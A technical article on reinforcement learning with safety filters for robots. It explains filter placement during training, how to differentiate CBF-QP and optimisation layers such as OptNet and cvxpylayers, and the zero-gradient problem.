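# Should gradients flow through safety filters during policy training?

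## Safety filters and where they can sit during training

A safety filter checks each action a learned controller outputs and replaces unsafe actions with safe ones. For example, suppose a neural network controls a wheeled robot half a metre from a wall and outputs a command to drive towards the wall at 2 m/s. The filter limits the robot's speed towards the wall, in metres per second, to its distance from the wall in metres, so it cuts the speed to 0.5 m/s. The limit shrinks as the robot gets closer, so the robot keeps slowing and never hits the wall. The filter would have left a command of 0.3 m/s unchanged. The 2 m/s command is the raw action, and the 0.5 m/s command that the motors carry out is the executed action.

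Whoever trains the network must decide what the filter does during training. The filter can be the network's last layer, so that gradients pass through it. It can sit outside the network and correct actions before they reach the motors. Or it can be left out of training and added only when the robot is deployed. In all three cases the robot avoids the wall as long as the filter is running, but the trained networks can differ a great deal.

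### The basic terms

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error. The controller is a policy, a rule that turns a state (the robot's position and whatever else it senses) into an action. A deterministic policy gives one action for each state. A stochastic policy gives a probability distribution, from which the robot draws its action. After each action comes a reward, a number that scores the step, for instance by progress towards a goal. The return is the sum of all later rewards, discounted by a factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 so that distant ones usually count for less:

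$$g_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma r_{t+2} + \gamma^2 r_{t+3} + \dots$$

Training looks for the policy with the highest expected return. Most current methods train a second network alongside it, the critic, which estimates the return that follows from a state, or from an action in a state. The second kind is written $q(s,a)$. Backpropagation is the procedure that works backwards through a network, layer by layer, to find how a small change in each weight would change the result. With a deterministic policy $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for the weights, it runs through critic and policy in one chain:

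$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(s)\,\nabla_a q(s,a)\big]$$

Here $J$ is the expected return. The right factor gives the direction in which to shift the action, and the left factor gives the change in the weights that shifts it that way. Many algorithms for stochastic policies instead make sampled actions more likely if they turned out better than expected and less likely if they turned out worse, which requires no derivative with respect to the action.

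### Which actions count as safe

An action that does no immediate harm can still make later harm unavoidable. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh et al., 2017) gives the example of a car heading for a cliff, which has to brake long before the edge. The paper also works through the case of a water tank that holds 100 litres. Water can flow in at up to 2 litres a second, and the inlet valve, once open, must stay open for at least three seconds. Opening it at 95 litres spills nothing immediately, but the tank may overflow before the valve can be closed, so the filter forbids opening it above 93 litres.

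The safe action set in a given state contains the actions after which the system can still be kept safe indefinitely. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) defines it formally. Let $\Omega^*$ be the largest set of non-failure states within which some policy can keep the system forever. An action is safe in state $s$ if every next state it could lead to lies in $\Omega^*$. Real filters seldom have the full safe action set, so they use the smaller set of actions they can verify as safe. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) requires that this check never pass an unsafe action, though it may reject a safe one.

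The filter also needs a rule for choosing the substitute. The commonest rule for continuous actions such as velocities is projection, which picks the safe action closest to the raw one:

$$\Phi(s,a) = \arg\min_{\tilde a}\ \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert \tilde a - a\rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to } \tilde a \text{ being in the safe action set of } s$$

If the set of safe actions is convex (it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points), exactly one safe action is closest to the proposed one. In the wall example, projection takes the smaller of the proposed speed and the limit. The limit comes from a control barrier function (CBF), which here is the distance to the wall. A CBF is non-negative on safe states, and limiting how fast it can decrease keeps the system in those states. With several such conditions, finding the closest action becomes a small optimisation problem called the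 CBF-QP. Other filters replace an unsafe action with a random safe one or with the output of a cautious backup controller. If the actions are discrete, a mask can set the probability of the forbidden ones to zero before the policy picks.

Most of this work began with three papers that appeared within six months. Alshiekh and colleagues built what they called a shield, which either gives the learner a list of safe actions or overrides an unsafe choice. They wrote the safety rule in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what must always or never happen, and computed in advance which actions could lead to a violation.

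*OptLayer* (Pham, De Magistris and Tachibana, 2017) put a projection layer into neural networks for robot arms. The layer takes the network's proposed joint movement and finds the nearest one that respects the limits on position, speed, torque and collision distance. It runs a fixed number of solver iterations, each of them differentiable.

Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, made the step much cheaper. They first fit a model that predicts how a monitored quantity, say a temperature, responds to the action. The model is linear in the action: the next value is roughly $c + g^\top a$, where $c$ is the current value and a small network computes $g$ from the state. If at most one limit $C$ binds at a time, the projection has a closed form:

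$$\Phi(s,a) = a - \lambda g, \qquad \lambda = \max\!\Big(0,\ \frac{g^\top a + c - C}{g^\top g}\Big)$$

The formula takes a few lines of arithmetic and is differentiable almost everywhere. Because it accounts for only the next step, Dalal and colleagues add a margin so that corrections begin some way before the real boundary.

### The three placements

The table shows one training step for the robot at the wall under each filter placement, with a raw action of 2 m/s and a limit of 0.5 m/s.

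| | Filter in the policy | Filter in the environment | Filter added after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executed during training | 0.5 m/s | 0.5 m/s | 2 m/s |
| Usually stored as the action | 0.5 m/s | 2 m/s | 2 m/s |
| Outcome the critic links to 2 m/s | none, it scores executed actions only | a safe approach | a crash |
| Path of the gradient | critic, filter, network | critic, network | critic, network |

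With the filter in the policy, the policy's output is already the corrected action, and the critic learns values for corrected actions alone. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, who call this placement SP-RL, write the gradient for a deterministic policy as the chain above with one more link:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(s)\,\nabla_a \Phi(s,a)\,\nabla_{\tilde a}\, q(s,\tilde a)\big], \qquad \tilde a = \Phi(s,a)$$

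The middle factor is the filter's derivative, which measures how much the executed action changes when the raw action changes slightly. The critic's update also needs the filter, because it uses the value of the next action, and that action must be corrected too.

When the policy is stochastic, projection moves the probability of all unsafe actions onto the boundary of the safe set, and the resulting distribution generally has no closed-form expression. The estimator that Markgraf and colleagues adopt combines the value of the executed action with the log-probability of the raw one, so it doesn't include the filter's derivative. Gradients therefore flow through the filter, in the literal sense, only in algorithms that differentiate the critic with respect to the action.

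When the filter is part of the environment (SE-RL in the same paper), the learning algorithm doesn't change. Oh and colleagues call the result a filtered Markov decision process, in which taking action $a$ in state $s$ has the consequences and reward of taking $\Phi(s,a)$. The gradient passes from the critic through the raw action to the policy network without entering the filter, and the critic has to learn the filter's effect from data. This is the easiest way to train under a filter because it doesn't need the filter's derivative and works with any filter, including a black box.

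Krasowski and colleagues list four options for what to store under this placement: the raw action with the reward that followed; the same with a correction penalty for having needed the filter; the executed action with its reward; or both the second and third. The choice depends partly on the algorithm. On-policy methods learn only from the current policy's own behaviour, so they must store the raw action, as Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) point out in *Safety Filtering While Training*. Off-policy methods can also learn from actions the policy didn't choose, so they can treat the filter as an expert and store its corrections.

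Neither the data nor the architecture of a finished system shows where the filter sat during training, so someone judging the system needs to check in the code whether the update differentiates through the correction. Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026), in *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, store both the raw and the executed actions and train the policy towards the executed ones, yet no gradient passes through their filter. OptLayer is differentiable from end to end, but one of the training schemes that Pham and colleagues tried updates the network on raw actions and, in their words, treats the layer "as part of the environment". Dalal and colleagues remark that calling their correction a layer is "purely a semantical choice".

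A filter added after training does not affect how the policy learns. The policy trains on its own raw actions and their real consequences, including crashes, so training is usually confined to a simulator. In deployment, the filter starts changing the policy's actions, which never happened in training. The typical problem is chattering, where the policy pushes against the limit, the filter pushes back, and the robot jerks or stalls because training gave the policy no reason to try another route.

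People use "post-hoc filter" both for a filter added after training and for one that is part of the environment during training. This old confusion arises because "post" can refer to a place in the control loop or a point in time. The "post-posed" shield of Alshiekh and colleagues sits after the learner in the loop and can be active from the start of training. In *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (2023), a "post-shield" is added only after training. A policy trained with the filter can learn to plan around its corrections, while one trained without it may settle on a strategy that the filter will keep blocking. However, the policy trained without the filter has experienced crashes and been penalized for them, which the policy trained with it never has.

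### Internalising the constraint or relying on the filter

A policy has internalised a constraint if it proposes safe actions itself, so that its behaviour stays safe when the filter is off. It relies on the filter if it proposes unsafe actions that turn out well only because the filter corrects them. Suppose two robots are half a metre from a wall, and one's network proposes moving at 0.5 m/s while the other's proposes 2 m/s. The filter slows the second robot to 0.5 m/s, so both move at the same speed and collect the same reward. Without the filter, the second robot would hit the wall a quarter of a second later. Telling the two policies apart requires a log of the raw actions or a run without the filter, because the robots look the same on video when the filter is on. A single policy can also be mixed, proposing safe actions near obstacles it met often in training and relying on the filter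 elsewhere.

Alshiekh and colleagues already saw how a policy can come to rely on its safety filter. If the learner credits an overridden action with the reward of its replacement, they wrote, "picking unsafe actions can likely be part of an optimal policy", since the learner is never penalized for them. Penalizing overridden actions encourages the learner to avoid them but doesn't guarantee that it will, so their design keeps the shield on whether or not it uses a penalty. Markgraf and colleagues call the underlying effect action aliasing, in which many unsafe raw actions map to one executed action and so earn the same reward. Gadipudi and colleagues add a second cause of reliance. A filter that prevents near-collisions also keeps them out of the training data, so the policy gets no practice in the states where it would need it most.

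A policy's reliance on its safety filter is not a fault in itself. Oh and colleagues prove that a policy that is optimal under a filter, and runs with that same filter, gets as much reward in the long run as the best policy that respects the safety constraint. Their proof assumes that the filter always returns a safe action, leaves safe actions unchanged and stays the same over time, and that every episode starts from a state where safety is still achievable. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues also accept that an agent "may grow dependent on the safety filter", because in their setting the filter stays on. Whether a policy relies on its filter matters when such conditions fail.

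A deployed robot may have no filter, or one that is too slow to keep up. *CBF-RL* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025) studies humanoid robots, whose onboard computers have little time to solve an optimisation problem at every control step. It uses the filter only in simulation, aiming for a policy that is safe on the real robot without it. For teams of robots, the computation grows quickly, because five robots make 10 pairs that could collide and twenty make 190. A joint filter also needs the position and proposed action of every robot before any of them can move.

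The filter may also be wrong. If it misjudges the distance to the wall as 0.8 metres, it will allow a speed of 0.8 when the true limit is 0.5, and a policy that relies on the filter will move at the full 0.8. Neural network filters inherently carry this risk. *FAITH* (2026) trains its task policy under a learned filter, but its safety proof covers only the ideal filter that the learned one approximates, so the deployed controller has no safety guarantee.

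Engineers also change filters after training. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) describes policies that learn to "cooperate with the filter" and treats using the same filter in training and deployment as critical. Suppose someone doubles the speed the filter allows at each distance from the wall. The policy that proposes 0.5 m/s by itself still drives at 0.5 m/s, but the one that always proposes 2 m/s now drives at 1 m/s, a speed it never reached at that distance in training.

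## How to differentiate a CBF-QP or OptNet-style layer

The derivative of a filter in the policy is a matrix that takes a few lines to work out by hand when there is a single constraint. With several constraints, software finds it by solving a system of linear equations, which is slower and sometimes fails.

Consider a robot on a flat floor whose action is a velocity. The raw velocity is $v$ and the executed velocity is $\tilde v$. The letter $a$, which has denoted the action so far, now denotes the direction of a constraint.

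### The CBF condition and the quadratic program

Let $q$ be the robot's position and $h(q)$ the control barrier function. In symbols, the limit on how fast $h$ may fall, called the CBF condition, is

$$\dot h(q) \ge -\alpha\, h(q), \qquad \alpha > 0$$

If this holds at every moment, $h$ stays above the decaying curve $h(0)e^{-\alpha t}$, so a robot that starts with positive $h$ never reaches negative $h$. The constant $\alpha$ sets how late the filter intervenes. Half a metre from a wall, the robot can approach at up to 0.5 m/s with $\alpha = 1$ and up to 2 m/s with $\alpha = 4$.

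The rate $\dot h$ equals the gradient of $h$ times the velocity, so the condition is a linear inequality in the action:

$$a \cdot \tilde v \ge b, \qquad a = \nabla h(q), \quad b = -\alpha h(q)$$

The state alone determines $a$ and $b$. The inequality stays linear in the control $u$ for any system of the form $\dot q = f(q) + g(q)u$, because the part of $\dot h$ that comes from $f$ moves into $b$. If the action is an acceleration, it doesn't appear in $\dot h$, so the condition has to use the second derivative. *Learning Personalized Safety Interventions for Haptic Human-Robot Shared Control* (Zhang and Tron, 2026) does this for a drone with the condition $\ddot h \ge -k_1 h - k_2 \dot h$, which is also linear in the action.

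With one such inequality for each obstacle, the CBF-QP is

$$\tilde v = \arg\min_{u}\ \tfrac12\lVert u - v\rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to } a_i \cdot u \ge b_i \text{ for every } i$$

The condition assumes continuous time, but a simulator holds each action for a short step $\Delta t$. Yang and colleagues prove how much of the guarantee survives. If $\alpha\Delta t$ is at most 1 and the robot stays in a bounded region, then after $k$ steps

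$$h(q_k) \ge (1-\alpha\Delta t)^k\, h(q_0) - \frac{\mu(\Delta t)}{\alpha \Delta t}$$

where $\mu$ bounds the error made by treating $h$ as linear over one step. This error shrinks faster than the step itself, so the last term vanishes as the steps get shorter, and Yang and colleagues regard steps of up to about 0.01 seconds as short enough. For a flat wall $h$ really is linear and $\mu$ is zero. With $\alpha = 1$ and a step of 0.01 seconds, a robot at 0.5 metres that moves as fast as the filter allows ends the step at 0.495 metres.

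### One constraint

With one constraint the program needs no solver. If $a \cdot v \ge b$, the raw velocity is safe and the filter leaves it alone. Otherwise the closest safe velocity lies on the boundary $a \cdot \tilde v = b$, and the shortest way there runs along $a$, at right angles to the boundary. So $\tilde v = v + \lambda a$ for some number $\lambda$, and substituting this into the equation of the boundary gives $\lambda$. Both cases fit in one formula:

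$$\tilde v = v + \lambda a, \qquad \lambda = \max\!\Big(0,\ \frac{b - a\cdot v}{\lVert a\rVert^2}\Big)$$

Dalal and colleagues' closed form is the same expression with $a = -g$ and $b = c - C$.

When the filter is idle, $\tilde v = v$ and the derivative is the identity matrix $I$. When it acts, $v$ appears twice, once directly and once inside $\lambda$, and differentiating both terms gives

$$\frac{\partial \tilde v}{\partial v} = I - \frac{a a^\top}{\lVert a\rVert^2}$$

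The subtracted matrix extracts the part of a vector that points along $a$, so the derivative removes any change towards or away from the boundary and keeps any change parallel to it. The derivative does not depend on $b$ or the size of the violation.

Now suppose the wall is 0.5 metres to the robot's right and $\alpha = 1$. Moving right reduces the distance, so $a = (-1, 0)$ and $b = -0.5$, which limits the rightward speed to 0.5 m/s.

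| Raw velocity | $\lambda$ | Executed velocity | Derivative |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.3, 1) | 0 | (0.3, 1) | diag(1, 1) |
| (2, 1) | 1.5 | (0.5, 1) | diag(0, 1) |
| (5, 1) | 4.5 | (0.5, 1) | diag(0, 1) |

The raw velocities (2, 1) and (5, 1) lead to the same executed velocity and the same derivative. If the critic's gradient at the executed velocity is (3, 2), the gradient that reaches the network is (0, 2) in both cases. The rightward component is lost, so the policy gets no signal about how far its proposed velocity exceeded the limit.

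The zero falls so neatly on one coordinate only because this wall is parallel to an axis. For a slanted wall at the same distance with $a = (-0.6, -0.8)$, the filter turns (2, 1) into (1.1, −0.2), and the derivative is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.64 & -0.48 \\ -0.48 & 0.36\end{pmatrix}$$

The matrix has rank one even though none of its entries is zero. Raising the raw rightward speed by 0.1 changes the executed velocity by (0.064, −0.048), which is a shift along the wall. Someone inspecting the gradients of a trained system may therefore see nonzero values in every coordinate even though the gradient along one direction is missing.

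### Several constraints

With several constraints there is usually no simple formula, because nobody knows in advance which of them will bind. A solver finds $\tilde v$, and the derivative comes from the equations that any solution has to satisfy, the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions. They give each constraint a multiplier $\lambda_i \ge 0$, which measures how hard that constraint pushes the action. For the CBF-QP the two equations are

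$$\tilde v - v - \sum_i \lambda_i a_i = 0, \qquad \lambda_i\,(a_i\cdot\tilde v - b_i) = 0 \ \text{ for every } i$$

In the first equation, the executed action equals the raw action plus the pushes from the constraints. In the second, a constraint can push only if the executed action lies exactly on its boundary. The solution must also satisfy every constraint.

Now collect the unknowns in $z = (\tilde v, \lambda)$ and write the equations as $F(z, v) = 0$. If $v$ changes slightly, $z$ has to change so that $F$ stays at zero. The implicit function theorem turns this into a formula, valid as long as the matrix $\partial F/\partial z$ is invertible:

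$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial v} = -\Big(\frac{\partial F}{\partial z}\Big)^{-1}\frac{\partial F}{\partial v}$$

The first rows of the result are the filter's derivative. The formula uses only the solution, so the choice of solver and the number of iterations don't matter. The appendix of Markgraf and colleagues omits the formula's minus sign, so coding it by hand as printed would give an idle filter the derivative $-I$ instead of $I$. Their experiments use a software package for this step.

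Write $s_i = a_i \cdot \tilde v - b_i$ for the slack of constraint $i$, its distance from binding. Differentiating the two KKT equations gives

$$d\tilde v - \sum_i a_i\, d\lambda_i = dv, \qquad \lambda_i\, a_i\cdot d\tilde v + s_i\, d\lambda_i = 0$$

A constraint with room to spare has $s_i > 0$ and $\lambda_i = 0$, so its equation reduces to $d\lambda_i = 0$ and it plays no part. An active constraint, one that binds and pushes, has $s_i = 0$ and $\lambda_i > 0$, and its equation becomes $a_i \cdot d\tilde v = 0$. The executed action can't move along $a_i$, however the raw action changes. Each independent active constraint removes one direction in this way. With the active $a_i$ as the rows of a matrix $A$, the derivative is

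$$\frac{\partial \tilde v}{\partial v} = I - A^\top (A A^\top)^{-1} A$$

For an action with $n$ components and $k$ independent active constraints, this matrix has rank $n - k$. When $k = 1$, it reduces to the earlier formula.

If a second wall stands in front of the robot, 0.4 metres away in the second coordinate, then $a_2 = (0, -1)$ and $b_2 = -0.4$. The filter now changes the raw velocity (2, 1) to (0.5, 0.4), with multipliers 1.5 and 0.6. Both constraints are active, so the derivative is the zero matrix. Any raw velocity above 0.5 in the first coordinate and above 0.4 in the second gives the same result, so the gradient that reaches the network is zero whatever the critic's gradient is. For a drone moving in three dimensions, the gradient keeps two directions next to one wall, one where two walls meet, and none in a corner of the room.

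Markgraf and colleagues describe the geometry of the raw actions that a safety filter maps to the same executed action. If the executed action is on a flat side of the safe action set, these raw actions form a line extending out of the set at right angles to that side. If it is at a corner, they fill a wedge called the normal cone.

Active constraints are not always independent in practice. If two sensors report the same wall, the QP contains the same constraint twice. The gradient still loses only one direction, but $AA^\top$ has no inverse and the two multipliers are no longer unique, because only their sum is determined. Removing duplicate constraints before solving the QP avoids this.

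Some filters keep the closed form by enforcing only one constraint at a time. In the two-dimensional navigation task of Yang and colleagues, $h$ is the smallest distance to any obstacle or wall, so the filter accounts only for the nearest one. This is fast, and in two dimensions the derivative never drops to zero. But the theorem about time steps assumes that $h$ has a continuous gradient, and the minimum of several distances does not have one where the two smallest are equal.

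This can fail near a corner. Suppose the wall ahead is 0.010 metres away and the wall on the right is 0.011 metres away. The filter limits only the forward speed, so a raw rightward speed of 2 m/s, which covers 0.02 metres in one step of 0.01 seconds, drives the robot into the right wall. A full CBF-QP would have limited both speeds.

### OptNet and cvxpylayers

Amos and Kolter (2017), in *OptNet*, turned this calculation into a neural-network layer. The layer's output is the solution of a general quadratic program:

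$$\min_z\ \tfrac12 z^\top Q z + p^\top z \quad \text{subject to } Ez = e,\ \ Gz \le r$$

Every matrix and vector in an OptNet layer's quadratic program may depend on the previous layer. A CBF-QP is the special case where $Q = I$, $p = -v$, there are no equality constraints, $G$ has rows $-a_i$, and $r$ has entries $-b_i$.

Backpropagation doesn't need the layer's full derivative matrix, only the product of the gradient with respect to the executed action and that matrix. Amos and Kolter compute this product by solving one linear system, the transpose of the differentiated KKT equations. For a projection filter, the first part of the solution is the gradient with respect to the raw action.

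To solve the QP, OptNet's solver has already factorised nearly the same matrix that appears in the backward pass's linear system, so the backward pass can reuse those factors. Factorising takes time that grows with the cube of the problem's size, while reusing the factors takes time that grows only with the square, so the backward pass adds almost no computation to the forward pass.

Training also requires solving many quadratic programs at once, one for each sample in a batch. Amos and Kolter wrote a GPU solver, qpth, that solved a batch of 128 programs, each with 100 variables and 100 constraints, in 0.18 seconds on average. Gurobi, a commercial solver, took 4.7 seconds to solve the same batch one program at a time on a CPU. Amos and Kolter put the practical limit at somewhat under 1,000 variables, and much lower for real-time use.

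OptNet requires the user to write the problem in its fixed matrix form. *Differentiable Convex Optimization Layers* (Agrawal, Amos and colleagues, 2019) removed that step with the package cvxpylayers. The user writes the problem much as it would appear on paper, in CVXPY, a Python language for convex optimisation. The package translates it into a cone program, a standard form that covers quadratic programs and many other convex problems, then calls a solver and translates the solution back. Both translations are linear or nearly linear maps, so their derivatives are fixed matrices, and the implicit function theorem gives the derivative of the solver.

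The wall example takes a dozen lines:

```python
import cvxpy as cp, torch
from cvxpylayers.torch import CvxpyLayer

u = cp.Variable(2)                 # executed velocity
v = cp.Parameter(2)                # raw velocity
A = cp.Parameter((1, 2))
b = cp.Parameter(1)
problem = cp.Problem(cp.Minimize(0.5 * cp.sum_squares(u - v)), [A @ u >= b])
layer = CvxpyLayer(problem, parameters=[v, A, b], variables=[u])

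raw = torch.tensor([2.0, 1.0], requires_grad=True)
executed, = layer(raw, torch.tensor([[-1.0, 0.0]]), torch.tensor([-0.5]))
executed.sum().backward()          # raw.grad is close to (0, 1)
```

The package accepts only problems that follow certain rules. One rule forbids multiplying two parameters together, so $b = -\alpha h$ has to be computed before the call, as it is here. Agrawal and colleagues found the package about as fast as qpth on dense quadratic programs and about five times as fast on large sparse ones.

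Agrawal and colleagues object to backpropagating through the solver's iterations, as OptLayer does, because this method has to be tailored to each solver and only approximates the derivative.

The same linear system also gives derivatives with respect to the constraint parameters. In the wall example, $\partial\tilde v/\partial\alpha = (0.5, 0)$, so raising $\alpha$ by 0.1 raises the permitted speed by 0.05 m/s. Zhang and Tron use such derivatives to tune $k_1$ and $k_2$ from a drone operator's feedback. The operator feels a force proportional to the filter's correction, then replays the flight and marks where the force should have been stronger or weaker. Adjusting $k_1$ and $k_2$ by gradient descent through cvxpylayers cut the mean squared error between the wanted and the generated force by 23%.

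A trainable $\alpha$ is a hazard in policy training. A larger $\alpha$ permits faster approaches to the safety boundary, which often earn more reward, so the optimiser may loosen the filter. Anyone evaluating a system with such a layer should check which of its parameters were fixed. Zhang and Tron keep theirs positive and below an upper limit.

### Where the computation fails

Sometimes no action satisfies all the constraints. Suppose the wall is still 0.5 metres to the robot's right and a sliding door 0.2 metres to its left closes in at 1 m/s. The CBF condition for the door requires a rightward speed of at least 0.8 m/s, but the one for the wall limits it to 0.5 m/s. The program is then infeasible, so it has no solution to execute or differentiate. Motor limits are a more common cause of infeasibility, for example when the robot can't brake hard enough. The safety guarantee covers only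 states in which the program has a solution, so training needs a rule for the others, such as switching to a backup controller.

A common remedy is to let the constraints give way at a price. The program gets an extra variable $\sigma$, the constraint becomes $a\cdot u \ge b - \sigma$, and the objective grows by $\tfrac{\rho}{2}\sigma^2$ with a large $\rho$. Now there is always a solution, though no longer always a safe one. With one constraint the derivative becomes

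$$I - \frac{aa^\top}{\lVert a\rVert^2 + 1/\rho}$$

With $\rho = 100$ in the original wall example, the filter maps the raw velocity (2, 1) to about (0.515, 1), slightly over the limit, and the derivative is about diag(0.01, 1). The gradient in the first component, which was lost before, now passes through at about one hundredth of its strength. A full-rank derivative can therefore be a sign that the filter is soft.

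Solvers also stop at a tolerance, which has two effects. The executed action may break the constraint by a tiny amount, and a small margin in $b$ takes care of that. The effect on the derivative is less obvious. A solver that stops early returns a slack $s$ and a multiplier $\lambda$ that are both slightly positive, where one of them should be zero. Putting these into the differentiated equations for the wall gives the first entry of the derivative as

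$$\frac{s}{s + \lambda}$$

For the raw velocity (2, 1), the multiplier $\lambda$ is 1.5, and a slack $s$ of one millionth makes the computed entry nearly zero, which is correct. But if the raw velocity is only a millionth over the limit, $\lambda$ is about as small as $s$, and the computed entry can be anything between 0 and 1.

In the wall example, the executed rightward speed is the smaller of the raw speed and 0.5, so the true derivative is also undefined at the kink at 0.5, where the slope changes from 1 to 0. Amos and Kolter prove that such kinks form a set of measure zero if $Q$ is positive definite and the equality constraints aren't redundant, so a randomly drawn raw action almost never lands on one. At the kink, there is still a generalised derivative called the Clarke subdifferential, which is the set of all weighted averages of the neighbouring derivatives. Here it consists of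 the matrices diag($t$, 1) with $t$ between 0 and 1.

When the linear system has no unique solution, cvxpylayers returns a least-squares solution, which Agrawal and colleagues call a heuristic. Deep learning also relies on a heuristic at the kinks of ordinary activation functions, on the grounds that these points have measure zero. That argument is weaker here because a policy that has learned to drive exactly at the limit spends much of its time near a kink.

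Near-singular systems can also make training fail. In *End-to-End Learning of Safe Optimal Feedback Control in High Dimensions*, Li, Kan and colleagues (2026) trained controllers for groups of simulated vehicles through a CBF-QP at every time step and compared several ways of computing the gradient. With cvxpylayers, training worked for 50 simple vehicles with 150 control variables in total, but failed for five quadcopters with only 20. Adding relaxation variables made training work for the five quadcopters, but not for 30.

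Li and colleagues blame badly conditioned KKT systems in the backward pass for the failure. Size can't be the only cause, since the task with 150 controls succeeded. The quadcopters' more complicated dynamics probably contribute. Li and colleagues' method, Jacobian-free backpropagation, skips the linear solve and handled all the groups, up to 100 quadcopters.

You can catch many of these faults with a quick test: change the raw action slightly, one coordinate at a time, rerun the filter, and compare the change in the executed action with the computed derivative. At (2, 1) in the wall example, adding 0.01 to the first coordinate should leave the executed action unchanged, and adding 0.01 to the second should change it by 0.01. The test is worth repeating in a corner and close to a kink, where the software is most likely to be wrong.

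### What it costs

Markgraf and colleagues timed 10,000 training steps of TD3 on the same processor, once with the filter in the policy and once with it in the environment. TD3 trains a deterministic policy by differentiating the critic with respect to the action. They used cvxpylayers for the filter in the policy. The table gives the training time with the filter in the policy as a multiple of the time with it in the environment.

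| Task | What the filter has to verify | Relative training time |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation among obstacles | the action lies in a given safe set | 3.56 |
| Pendulum | all possible next states lie in a safe set | 6.04 |
| Quadrotor | all possible next states lie in a safe set | 12.01 |
| Building energy management | all possible next states lie in a safe set | 12.25 |

Harder projections take more computation. In the navigation task, the program only checks whether one point lies in a set. In the other three, disturbances make the next state uncertain, so the program must fit a set of possible next states inside another set, which adds many auxiliary variables. The quadrotor and the building also have more state and action variables than the pendulum.

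Markgraf and colleagues attribute the extra time to computing derivatives with cvxpylayers, and they expect newer optimisation layers to reduce it. Part of the gap would probably remain even if the derivatives took no time to compute, because a filter in the policy has to solve its optimisation problem more often than one in the environment. Both solve it once for each action the robot takes, but the filter in the policy also solves it for every sample in every batch, both when the policy is updated and when the critic needs the corrected next action.

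These factors apply to cvxpylayers and to filters that need a solver. The closed form for one constraint takes a few multiplications in each of the forward and backward passes, and Yang and colleagues run it in 4,096 simulated environments in parallel. Memory can be the tighter limit for large problems. In Li and colleagues' experiments with 100 quadcopters, cvxpylayers peaked at 33 gigabytes of main memory, compared with 1.6 for their own method, and exceeded the graphics card's 16 gigabytes.

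## What the policy can and cannot learn from each gradient

Differentiating through a filter can make training several times slower, which would be justified if it let the policy learn something it can't learn with the filter in the environment. Markgraf and colleagues compared the two approaches mathematically and found that they have the same optimal behaviour and, for some algorithms, produce exactly the same weights. Where the results differ, the policy trained by differentiating through the filter often learns less.

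As in the previous section, $v$ is the raw velocity and $\tilde v = \Phi(s,v)$ is the executed velocity. Here $q$ again means the critic, not the robot's position.

### Both placements have the same best return

At every training step under either placement, the network outputs $v$, the filter turns it into $\tilde v$, and the environment returns a reward and a next state. The placements differ only in whether the filter counts as part of the policy or part of the environment. If the network weights are the same, the robot visits the same states with the same probabilities and collects the same rewards under both placements.

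Any return that a policy earns with the filter in the environment is also possible with the filter in the policy. Markgraf and colleagues prove the converse by taking an arbitrary policy over safe actions and building a raw policy that reproduces it. For each safe action, the raw policy proposes any action that the filter maps to it. At least one always exists, because the filter leaves safe actions unchanged. Both placements can therefore reach the same returns. The proof assumes a convex safe action set and covers only states where that set isn't empty.

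A policy can come to rely on the filter because it is free to propose any action that the filter maps to the best safe one. For the robot with a wall 0.5 metres to its right and a rightward limit of 0.5 m/s, the raw velocities (0.5, 1), (2, 1) and (5, 1) are all optimal if the best safe velocity is (0.5, 1). If the best safe velocity is (0.3, 1), only (0.3, 1) is optimal, because a projection never moves an unsafe action into the interior of the safe set. Under either placement, an optimal policy can therefore propose an unsafe action only where the best safe action lies on the boundary of that set.

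The theorem doesn't extend to a filter added after training. Gros, Zanon and Bemporad (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set*, examined Q-learning, which picks the action with the highest estimated value, and showed that projecting this action onto the safe set doesn't generally give the best safe action. Suppose the value of a velocity at the wall is

$$q(v) = -(v_1-2)^2 - (v_1-2)(v_2-1) - (v_2-1)^2$$

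The best velocity without a filter is (2, 1). The filter changes it to (0.5, 1), which has a value of −2.25, but the best safe velocity is (0.5, 1.75), which has a value of about −1.69. A robot that has to move right more slowly should make up for it by moving faster along the wall. Gros and colleagues recommend searching directly for the best action within the safe set.

A policy trained with the filter in place can also learn to compensate this way. At (0.5, 1) the gradient of $q$ is (3, 1.5). The filter's derivative removes the 3 and keeps the 1.5, so training raises the speed along the wall to 1.75.

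### The zero-gradient problem

Training with continuous actions rarely reaches the optimum, so the path towards it matters more than the theorem suggests. If the policy is deterministic, training can follow a different path under each placement.

When the filter is part of the policy, the network proposes (2, 1) and the robot executes (0.5, 1). If the critic's gradient at the executed velocity is (−1, 0.3), the robot would do better to approach the wall more slowly and move slightly faster along it. The filter's derivative is diag(0, 1), so the gradient at the proposed velocity is (0, 0.3). The network learns to speed up along the wall, but it keeps proposing 2 m/s towards it. This is because a gradient measures the effect of small changes, and lowering the proposal from 2 to 1.99 doesn't change the executed velocity. The robot would approach the wall more slowly only if the proposal fell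 below 0.5.

The robot therefore loses reward even while the filter is on, because it keeps approaching at 0.5 m/s when a slower approach would be better. Inside the safe set, the filter's derivative is the identity, so a gradient that favours speed can carry the proposal past the limit. Once the proposal is outside, no gradient from that state can bring it back. Updates from other states still might, because the same weights produce the proposals for every state.

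Lin, Hung and colleagues (2021) named the problem in *Escaping from Zero Gradient*. Their simplest example is a network with a single output that must not be negative. Projection then replaces every negative output with zero, as a ReLU (a standard activation function) does, so its slope is zero for those outputs. They expect the most trouble early in training, when the network's proposals are likely to be far outside the permitted set.

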